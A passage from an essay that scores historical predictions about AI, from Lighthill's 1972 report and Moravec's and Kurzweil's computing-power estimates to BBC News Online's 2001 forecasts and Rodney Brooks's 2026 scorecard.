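A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more facts in the same time, so Lighthill did not expect faster machines to make general methods of reasoning practical.

Programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion if people told them where to look. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which used detailed chemical knowledge to work out the structure of molecules. He concluded that programs succeeded only in narrow areas where their makers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge. He applied this even to a thesis he admired, in which Terry Winograd of MIT described a program that could converse about blocks on a table. Lighthill thought the program would run into the explosion if it were extended to a much wider subject.

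The arithmetic still holds, so programs can't check every combination. But Lighthill based his conclusion on the assumption that people would have to supply the knowledge. Modern programs get most of it from data, so a single language model can answer questions about thousands of subjects.

Several of his statements are specific enough to check:

| Lighthill's view in 1972 | What happened | How long it held |
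|---|---|---|
| Machine reading of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989 | 17 years |
| A machine could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, like the ten digits | Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx recognised about 1,000 words from speakers it had never heard in 1988 | 16 years |
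| Versatile, commercially valuable translation programs were unlikely | Rough translation was free on the web in 1997, and neural networks made it much better from 2016 | 25 to 44 years |
| General learning systems with a large store of knowledge would not arrive in the 20th century | None did | to its full term |
| AI would break up as a field within about 25 years | Its specialties drifted apart, but the field survived and neural networks later gave them a common method | partly right |

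Lighthill adopted the fourth view, which he presented as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work. It is his best forecast because he held it against scientists who had written to him about the prospect of all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that exceeded human intelligence by 2000. He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so the language models of the 2020s don't disprove it.

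### The televised debate and the cuts

The BBC broadcast a debate about the report from the Royal Institution in London in June 1973. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, opposed him. Michie's group had built Freddy, a robot that could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them. McCarthy defended AI as a science of its own, and he later wrote that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal supports him on that, though its predictions were not much more cautious as a result.

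Lighthill's claim about robots has stayed true longer than most of his others. By late 2026 no robot could do close to the full range of physical work that a person can, even though text-only programs had become very general.

The British government ended support for AI at all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's report, and confidence in the field did not recover there for almost a decade. Lighthill had predicted that robot research would lose prestige and then money. The prediction came true in Britain, but this is weak evidence that he had judged the science correctly, because he had made it to the body that funded the research.

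American funders had already made cuts. In 1966 a committee led by Pierce found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government stopped funding translation projects. Money for neural networks almost disappeared after Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions could not do certain tasks. The Defense Department's research agency reduced its AI spending around 1973.

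The period historians often call the first AI winter was uneven. Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who described the decade from about 1975 as a boom, and Danny Hillis, who found MIT's laboratory growing explosively in 1974. Forecasts of human-level AI nevertheless became rare. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. The true number was probably higher, since he found others that the collectors had missed. But most researchers had learned by the mid-1970s how hard the problem was, according to the histories he read.

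### Expert systems and the next winter

Funding returned in the early 1980s for a more modest product, the expert system. Such a system, MYCIN for example, applied rules that programmers had obtained by questioning specialists. The first commercial success, R1, checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which parts each customer's machine needed. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and was developing 500 more. During the 1980s AI grew from a business worth a few million dollars into one worth billions.

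R1's success did not suggest that human-level AI was near. The program could only configure computers, and it could not learn. A 1984 article in *Fortune* reported that Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, thought such systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The boom fitted Lighthill's conclusion that programs worked when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Japan announced a more ambitious plan in 1981, a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. Britain restored much of its AI funding in response, but the Japanese project ended without producing such computers.

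Senior researchers worried about the excitement. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations might end in disaster, and he urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. His sceptical forecast came true in about three years. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up, and companies were finding that large collections of rules were expensive to keep up to date.

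## Dates calculated from computing power: Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

By the 1980s most AI researchers had stopped naming dates for human-level AI. Several of the forecasters who still named dates estimated how much computing the human brain does, then calculated when a machine of the same power would be cheap. This method avoided the question of how hard the science was. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University worked out the calculation in the most detail. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, and Ray Kurzweil relied on the same trend in hardware. Their final dates for machines that match or surpass people run from 2029 to about 2050, so none of them has passed yet.

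### From the retina to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because biologists understand it well and programs for robot vision do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, some ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer that matched the retina would have to perform

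1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The next step is to find out how far computers were from that figure. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1999 Apple sold a laptop for $1,600 that, according to Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, performed more than 500 million instructions per second. That is about 310 million for $1,000, so computing per dollar had to grow by a factor of

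10¹⁴ ÷ (3.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 320,000, or about 18.3 doublings.

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. Moravec found that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The table shows the year in which $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing at each rate, using his estimate of the brain's computing power and estimates a hundred times lower and higher.

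| Doubling time | Brain = 10¹² | Brain = 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | Brain = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2011 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 18 months | 2016 | 2026 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2022 | 2036 | 2049 |

Moravec expected such home computers before 2030, close to the middle of the table. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only 7 to 13 years, because a hundredfold is fewer than seven doublings. Kurzweil emphasized this, telling a critic in 2000 that if his own estimate was a thousand times too low, the date would slip by nine years. His answer assumes that very fast growth will continue, but the table shows that the doubling time affects the date at least as much as the brain estimate does.

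Some experts' estimates also differed by far more than a hundredfold. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a 1992 workshop at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the larger gap would take 35 years longer to close.

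### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in 24 years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he had put the brain's switching operations at 10¹² per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could reach that power in about ten years by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s no such project was likely, so he allowed about 20 years for a supercomputer, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. Since nobody made either effort, neither date counts as a failed forecast.

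In the mid-1980s, while preparing his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec switched to estimating the brain's computing power from the retina's. He scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. For his 1998 calculation he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. He also lowered the price to $1,000. Together these changes required a hundred times more computing power per dollar, yet the date stayed at about 2030. Moravec attributed this to computing costs falling faster than he had assumed.

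Moravec offered one check on his estimate. At the specialized task of examining chess moves, Deep Blue performed the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the estimate implied an even match. This is weak support, because nobody had measured how much of Kasparov's brain was working on chess, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

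Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing by 2019, and he gave about the same date on television in Jim Lehrer News Hour's *Interview with Ray Kurzweil* (1999). His date was earlier than Moravec's despite the higher estimate. Reaching it from a 1999 laptop required computing per dollar to double about every nine months for twenty years. Kurzweil accepted this rate because he believed that the growth was itself speeding up, under what he called the law of accelerating returns.

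Moravec predicted the hardware date well. In 2020 Nvidia launched a $699 graphics card that could perform about 120 trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. At ordinary precision it was about a quarter as fast, and it was a specialised chip, whereas Moravec had in mind a general-purpose computer. Kurzweil had expected computers to match his estimate of the brain's speed by 2019, but the 2020 card was still about a hundred times too slow for its price.

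### When the machines would be intelligent

An intelligent machine needs more than the computing power of a brain, and the three men allowed different amounts of time between the hardware and the intelligence. Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s, but wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robots would only start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

Vinge predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, followed by an upheaval he called the Singularity. He based his forecast "largely" on the trend in hardware. In his paper's abstract, he wrote that the technological means to create such intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. In the text he noted a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge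 (2010) repeated the range and said he still considered the event the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe.

Vinge made his forecast harder to score by allowing four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", biological improvements to the brain, and connections between people and computers so close that the users could reasonably count as superhuman. In 1993 he already thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks in any written intelligence test. By that standard, a mathematician who proves the Riemann hypothesis with an AI model's help might qualify. The runaway progress that Vinge expected to follow would be much easier to recognise, and it had not happened by late 2026.

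Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would pass valid Turing tests by 2029. He recalled in RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) that the date caused alarm, and that a conference of 1,000 people at Stanford agreed computers would do this but thought it would take a hundred years. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he also predicted the Singularity for 2045. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he keeps both dates in his 2024 sequel and predicts that computers will reach human intelligence in 2029. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that he now thinks 2029 may be too cautious.

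### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) puts the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

The rules, set out by Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, make the test far harder than the five-minute games that language models have won. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation. All the candidates may invent their life stories. The computer then has to do two things:

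- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- receive a median rank for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people.

A machine that was exactly as convincing as a person could easily fail. If the judges could not tell any of the candidates apart, chance would decide the rankings, and the computer would meet the second condition only somewhat more than half the time. Each session includes at least three such trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer has to pass. They left that to a committee with one member representing each side and a neutral third member.

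The committee also chooses the judges, and it is free to choose trained ones. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, points out that fooling many ordinary people is not the same as fooling a trained judge. Kurzweil has not tried to win on easier terms. In 2014 he rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed, according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

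Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, so a machine that had learned from books would lack the knowledge it needed to pass as human. His objection applies directly to language models, though he made it twenty years before they became good. Their success in short conversations counts against it, but a two-hour conversation with an expert would be a better test.

The bet is still open. The final session is due in 2029, but any committee member can call an earlier one by paying for it. In September 2025, 524 forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). A user commenting on the prediction-market question *AGI When?* was more doubtful, arguing that no company would train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. Instructing models to adopt a human persona has worked, which suggests that special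 training may not be necessary.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil also published many short-range predictions, which people can already score. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In a 2010 essay he listed 147 of the predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct:

(115 + 12) ÷ 147 ≈ 86%.

This is the source of the 86% accuracy that RIA Novosti still quoted in 2026 as if it covered his forecasts in general.

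Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them. Most were readers of LessWrong, a website popular with people interested in AI and forecasting. Nine of them gave 531 verdicts on a five-point scale from true to false, and these were split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong and colleagues called the result surprisingly good for Kurzweil, but they found his self-assessment very inaccurate and thought this inaccuracy cast some doubt on his later predictions.

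Part of the gap comes from generous marking, and part may come from which predictions were marked. Fourmilab (2011), a website that reviewed the same predictions, used the timeline at the back of the book and noted that many predictions in the main text seemed more ambitious. Kurzweil was right that cables would start to disappear from computers, but wrong that people would create most text by dictating it.

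Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers, who rated more than half of 105 statements about 2019 plainly false. Kurzweil had expected that by then paper books would be rare and displays built into glasses or contact lenses would be routine. His predictions were therefore much less accurate at twenty years than at ten. This fits poorly with his argument that exponential trends make the distant future predictable, although forecasters are normally less accurate over longer periods. The percentages also do not measure skill, since a forecaster can raise his score by predicting things that nearly everyone expects.

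### Hardware and ideas

Critics object that having faster computers does not mean anyone knows how to write an intelligent program. McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that only ideas were missing. Moravec had concluded the opposite in the early 1970s, when he found that the laboratory's large computer was far too slow even for basic stereo vision.

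Moravec used this to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept working with machines that performed about a million instructions per second, because their budgets shrank as computers became cheaper. In his view, the field had spent those thirty years with insect-level computing power, which was too little to reach intelligence. Chess was the exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines.

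But human-level AI did not arrive with powerful machines. Kurzweil wrote in *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005) that IBM's Blue Gene/L already performed 100 trillion calculations a second, Moravec's figure for the brain. No program could converse well on most subjects until fifteen or more years later. The delay supports the critics, though Moravec could answer that the owners of such computers were using them for physics rather than AI.

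Vinge thought that writing the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil thought brain scans would provide the software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his argument that the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that models of the brain would follow closely. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists his prediction that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but language models were developed with almost no use of this kind of work.

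Recent progress nevertheless supports the hardware forecasters' emphasis on computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had over 100 times as many adjustable numbers as GPT-2 from the year before and almost the same design, but given a few examples, it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months since 2012, but concluded that the growth in computing had contributed even more to progress. Some of the better methods also depended on the hardware, since researchers needed powerful computers to find out which designs work at a large scale.

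Moravec's chart, however, tracked the price of computing, while the trend that mattered was the amount of computing used to train the largest models. That amount grew four- or fivefold a year, much faster than prices fell, because companies kept increasing their budgets. Moravec had assumed that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, but companies have since spent far more than that on training a single model.

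They needed to, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Training LLaMa-3.1-405B took about six operations for each adjustable number and each fragment of text:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A brain that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 years would do about 10²³, almost 400 times fewer. So a calculation based on the power of an adult brain gives a date when people might be able to run a human-level program cheaply, but leaves out the computation needed to produce one. Moravec anticipated this. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the machine in a robot, to learn from examples and copy the results into every robot sold.

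### Shane Legg's forecast, and how close they came

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had read Kurzweil's book about ten years earlier and accepted its argument that computing would keep growing exponentially. He expected data to grow exponentially too, and he expected algorithms that could use both to become more valuable. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast of human-level AI unchanged. His probability distribution for its arrival peaked at 2025 and had an average of 2028, provided nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In 2023 he still gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

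Legg's peak year has passed without general agreement that AGI exists. This is little evidence against him, because even the most likely single year had only a small share of the probability. Some people think AGI had arrived by then. Chen argues in *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence* that language models already meet reasonable standards for AGI, but acknowledges that many experts disagree. Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by about the end of 2019. GPT-3, which came only months later, would be a fair candidate, although he had not defined the term.

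These forecasters have done better than Simon, Good or Minsky, whose dates fell decades before anything like the systems of 2026. Part of the advantage comes from choosing later dates, and anyone who had guessed "forty years" in the 1990s would look equally good today. But Moravec and Legg also based their dates on growth in computing power, and AI did start to improve quickly once researchers could use much more of it. Moravec published his argument when, by his account, many long-time researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Kurzweil deserves less credit for his reasons, because he was too optimistic about the price of hardware and expected the software to come from brain scans.

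Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would overtake people. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines did overtake people at theorem proving before manual skills, and robots still can't do most physical work. Social interaction, at least in writing, has turned out to be easier for machines than he thought.

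## BBC News Online's predictions of September 2001

In September 2001, shortly before Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* opened in British cinemas, BBC News Online published a series of articles about AI. The series shows what forecasts an ordinary reader could come across in a single month. Journalists prefer striking claims, but the series is still a fairer sample of predictions than the famous quotations from Simon or Minsky, which later writers often picked because they had turned out wrong.

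The reporters gave different impressions of how bold researchers still were. In *Past is the future for Hollywood's robots*, Mark Ward (2001) wrote on 10 September that few sensible researchers still made the "sweeping predictions" of the early years. Two days later, in *Computer babbles like a baby*, Joanna Chen (2001) reported an Israeli businessman's prediction that computers would converse naturally with people within ten years. In *Predicting AI's future*, on 21 September, Kevin Anderson (2001) interviewed Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, who looked ahead as far as 2050.

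| Forecast | Source | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers will handle switchboards and schedules by voice, talking naturally | Jack Dunietz | 2010 | the tasks came roughly on time, natural talk did not |
| Computers will converse naturally with people | Jack Dunietz | 2011 | failed on date, came true about 2023 |
| Robots could "soon" be as common as mobile phones | Mark Ward | none given | failed on any ordinary reading of "soon" |
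| Brain science will supply "templates of intelligence" | Ray Kurzweil | 2031 | open, but AI has advanced by another route |
| Robots will spread as computers did, 40 years behind them | Inman Harvey | about 2041 | open |
| Intelligent machines, including robots, will be all around us | Rodney Brooks and others | 2050 | open |
| A robot that copes with obstacles will come before a machine equal to a person | Martin Smith | none given | came true |

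### Hal, a computer raised as a child

Jack Dunietz, president of a company called Artificial Intelligence, or Ai, based his forecast on Hal, a program that shared its name with the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anat Treister-Goren, a neurolinguist at the company, taught Hal by typing to it, sometimes for hours a day.

Treister-Goren and Hutchens, in *Creating AI*, a 2001 conference paper, explained that they were trying to build the child machine Turing had proposed. Hal started with keyboard characters and no grammar. One part of the program used the preceding characters to predict the next one. It improved its predictions in two ways:

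- It joined pairs of symbols into a single new symbol. Letters could build up into words, so the program could use "ball" as context instead of just the last "l".
- It put pairs of symbols into classes, and classes into larger classes. It could then apply what it had learned about a common word to a rare one.

Hal could reverse either step if it didn't help. A second part of the program learned which replies brought rewards. When a reply went wrong, the trainer deleted everything from the mistake onward and typed a better ending. Hal treated the characters she kept as rewarded and the place where she began deleting as punished.

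This is surprisingly close to how developers train language models. They choose the pieces of text that a model predicts in much the same way, often by repeatedly joining common pairs of symbols. Hal worked on a much smaller scale. At its first milestone, it used about ten words, including "juice" and "bunny", and responded sensibly to about 60.

Chen reported that Hal had "fooled experts" in a version of the Turing test for a 15-month-old child. Treister-Goren and Hutchens describe a much weaker test, in which one psycholinguist read a transcript and concluded that Hal talked like a child of that age. She did not question Hal herself or have to choose between it and a real child. Treister-Goren and Hutchens call her "unsuspecting", but they also say that she learned Hal was a program and still explained some of its mistakes in biological terms. When Hal replied "block" instead of "book",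 for example, she attributed the error to the words sounding alike, although Hal had never heard or made a sound.

Toddlers are also easy to imitate because people expect them to give irrelevant answers. In a later transcript, the trainer tells Hal they need to take something to eat, and Hal replies "bananastory? night now". Chen wrote that Hal "knows that monkeys eat bananas", but the program had picked up the phrase in an earlier conversation about a zoo. Reusing it at a suitable moment was an achievement for such a small program, but it is weak evidence that Hal knew anything about monkeys.

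Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the University of Southampton, had already objected to the test in an email to a news agency. In *Re: Turing Test question*, Harnad (2001) called Hal newsworthy but denied that an infant Turing test existed. He thought a machine had to match everything a person could do, for a lifetime if necessary. He also considered Hal's lack of a body a greater handicap than its age, because a program that connects words only with other words has no link to the things they describe. Language models have shown that a program can converse well without a body, but they have not met Harnad's full standard, which includes physical abilities.

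### Natural conversation, twelve years late

Techdirt's *Hal Lives! But Talks Like A Baby* (2001) reported in March that Ai wanted Hal to converse like a five-year-old in the near future, but admitted that the program was not intelligent. No program could converse at that level in 2003 or 2005. In September 2006 The Register's *The Emperor's New AI* (2006) still called intelligent computers a "pipe-dream".

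Reports of the company's larger goal varied. Chen wrote of natural conversation within ten years, but Goldin (2001) wrote in a Reuters article, *Hal! When will you grow up?*, that the company expected Hal to have the intelligence of a human in a decade. That much bolder forecast would have meant human-level AI by 2011.

Hal seems to have made no further progress. Jason Hutchens, the company's chief scientist, left in 2001. In 2010, a blogger looked for the project and found a company website with an iPhone app and a chatbot (*megahal jason hutchens and ai ltd nv*, 2010). The blogger thought the chatbot was more advanced than the 15-month-old Hal but not very different from ELIZA, and found no news of the child machine.

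Other programs were no closer in 2001. The International Herald Tribune (2001) called that year's Loebner contestants "far too clumsy" to fool the judges.

Dunietz did better on the practical tasks. In October 2011, ten years and a month after Chen's article, Apple built the voice assistant Siri into the iPhone. It could make appointments and place calls, and companies were already using speech recognition to direct callers. But Siri could handle only the kinds of request its makers had prepared for. People could first converse naturally with a computer about most subjects when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they could speak to it aloud in 2023. The Computer History Museum says today's chatbots "seem to converse intelligently" but are not conscious. Dunietz's forecast required only conversation, not consciousness, so it came true about twelve years late.

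The company was right to let a program learn language instead of writing the rules by hand, but wrong about what was missing. In *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, a fuller copy of the Reuters article, Hutchens said the computers of 2001 were already powerful enough and "we don't know the secret yet". The fastest supercomputer of that year performed about 7 trillion operations a second. Training GPT-3, which came before ChatGPT and was less reliable in conversation, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. On the 2001 machine this would have taken

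3 × 10²³ ÷ (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,400 years.

A more efficient method might need much less, but nobody has produced a comparable model with a computer of that era.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, read the Reuters article and made a better forecast. Harvey Newstrom (2001), in *RE: Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, quotes him as putting the company's chance of passing the Turing test in ten years at zero unless it adopted a completely new theory. Yudkowsky also guessed that Hal's babble was not a simple case of something that could scale up. He was right about the decade, but his guess about scaling is harder to judge. Hal did not scale up, but predicting the next symbol did once researchers combined it with large neural networks and far more text. Ai kept the details of its algorithms secret, so it is unclear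 how much further Hal could have gone.

### Templates from the brain and computers from 1978

Anderson's forecasts came from a webcast with Kurzweil, Brooks and Colin Angle, the chief executive of iRobot. Brooks was a founder of iRobot (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), so he and Angle were both selling robots, and Kurzweil had written two optimistic books about AI.

Kurzweil expected that within 30 years people would understand the human brain well enough to obtain "templates of intelligence" for building strong AI, by which he meant machines with broad, human-like intelligence. He had given a slightly earlier date that summer, when Highfield (2001), in *Could androids ever dream of electric sheep?*, quoted him as saying that researchers would finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029.

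Neither date has passed, but neuroscience is a long way behind this schedule. In 2025 researchers published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain is more than a million times larger, and a map of its connections would not by itself explain how it thinks. AI has meanwhile advanced without the templates. Neural networks are loosely modelled on nerve cells, but BBC News' *Timeline* (2001), part of the same series, dates that idea to 1943, so it can't be the new understanding that Kurzweil predicted.

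Brooks said AI was at about the stage the personal computer industry had reached in 1978, when buyers had few machines to choose from and the machines could do little. He didn't give a dated forecast, but the comparison can be used to make one. In 2001, 23 years after 1978, just over half of American households owned a personal computer. At the same pace, AI would reach a similar position in 2024, and by the end of that year some 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

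The comparison works less well for the years in between. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, three years after Brooks's starting point, and it soon became standard in offices. Nothing similar happened to AI in 2004. The good match in 2024 may be luck, especially as Brooks was describing the industry in 2001, not choosing a date.

The forecasts for 2050 can't be judged yet, and their vagueness will make them hard to judge even then. Anderson reported that experts expected intelligent machines all around us by the middle of the century, and Brooks expected "all kinds of intelligent robots". But Anderson also wrote that AI was already everywhere, because learning algorithms controlled fuel injection in cars and AI routed phone calls. If such things count, the forecast about machines was already true in 2001. Brooks defended his forecast by pointing out that nobody had expected four computers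 in a kitchen, meaning the chips in coffee makers and refrigerators. Those chips are common, but few people would call the appliances that contain them intelligent.

Both men also said that strong AI would arrive gradually. Kurzweil spoke of "thousands of these benign steps". Research did proceed through many small improvements, though most people encountered the results suddenly when ChatGPT appeared. Measured ability can also rise abruptly, as ARC-AGI-3 scores did in 2026.

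### Small robots

Ward's article argued instead that AI researchers should build small robots rather than imitate human reasoning. Inman Harvey, a roboticist at the University of Sussex, said the field was turning to the adaptive behaviour of simple animals. Martin Smith, chairman of the Cybernetics Society, thought a robot that could cross a cluttered floor would be more useful than a machine equal to a human and would be finished sooner.

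Smith was right that cleaning robots would come before human-level AI. iRobot launched its Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, while people still disagree about whether anyone has built human-level AI. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a company Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But Smith seems to have been wrong that such robots would be more useful than a machine with human intelligence.

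Ward also wrote that people could learn more about intelligence by copying creatures that creep or crawl than by building a brain. So far this has been a poor guide to progress in AI. Researchers made their largest advances in language and mathematics with programs that had no bodies and owed little to insect-like robots. Smith was also too dismissive of simulation, which he called "not really a very useful tool". Highfield had already described robots at Brandeis University whose bodies and control systems had evolved in a computer before a machine built them. Many walking robots now learn their movements in simulation first.

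Harvey said robots were "running 40 years behind computers", which would make them about as common in 2041 as computers were in 2001. He said the world had half a dozen computers in the 1950s, and that he was carrying three himself in 2001. According to the BBC's timeline, 742,500 industrial robots were in use in 2000. About 4.7 million were in use by 2024, so the number had doubled roughly every nine years. At that rate there would be about 17 million in 2041, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of computers in use in 2001. Including home robots, most of which only clean floors, narrows the gap considerably.

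Ward added that robots could "soon" be as indispensable and as common as mobile phones. After 25 years they are neither.

### The five computers and other old failures

Anderson introduced the new forecasts by citing two old mistakes. In the first, Anderson wrote, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, had "famously predicted" in the 1940s that the world might want as many as five computers. Anderson gave no source, and nobody has found a record of Watson saying it. The story may come from his son, Thomas Watson Jr, who told IBM's shareholders in 1953 that the company had expected five orders from a sales trip for a new computer and received 18. If so, five was the number of orders IBM expected from one trip, rather than a forecast of world demand.

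Anderson's second example was the 1950s prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1968, which slightly rounds Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline. Ward used Simon's forecast that machines could do any human work within twenty years, but made it bolder by saying they would "surpass" people.

Ward explained such failures by saying that 40 years of work had shown intelligence to be much harder to recreate than the pioneers thought. Anderson wrote that experts "remain optimistic", but did not ask what had changed or quote anyone who disagreed.

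The timeline also covered the failures unevenly. It recorded that the robot Shakey lost its funding when its shortcomings became apparent. For 1973 it included Edinburgh's robot Freddy but not Lighthill's report. It mentioned the spread of expert systems in the 1980s but not the collapse of the market for AI computers in 1987.

### Other coverage in 2001

The wider press printed widely differing timetables, several of them in Highfield's article in the *Daily Telegraph*. Moravec called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", while Jordan Pollack, who led the Brandeis project, thought robots like the boy in Spielberg's film were at least a century away. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Southampton, expected the equivalent of an insect first and perhaps eventually a smart mouse. Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001), which announced a December television discussion with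 Kurzweil, said that some reputable computer scientists expected machines to surpass people within several decades.

Newspapers also disagreed about whether machine intelligence would arrive at all. The Independent's *Almost Human* said "surely the day is coming" when machines that looked like children would walk the streets. At the end of the year, The Economist's *2001: a disappointment?* (2001) said that computers' intelligence "does not touch our own" and that prevailing scientific opinion seemed to be that it never would. Ward was therefore wrong if he meant that forecasts had become modest, though he could have replied that he meant only those of sensible researchers.

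The Economist argued that engineers could not organise software as complex as the brain from the top down, so intelligent software would have to organise itself from the bottom up. This describes trained neural networks fairly well. But The Economist treated neural networks as an earlier approach whose promise had faded, and expected more from programs that evolved by mutation and selection. Like Hutchens, it was also wrong about hardware, claiming that "there was plenty of processing power."

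### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published several dozen forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018). He started from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He labelled events "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. He promised to score the forecasts every January until 2050. They were much better than "all kinds of intelligent robots" because readers could check their wording and dates.

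Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his forecasts had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. He counts as a success his forecast that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research already published. He says language models fit this description, because they became the centre of attention in 2023 and depend on a method published in 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year. A stricter judge would mark the forecast wrong, because language models are neural networks with many layers, and training such networks is deep learning.

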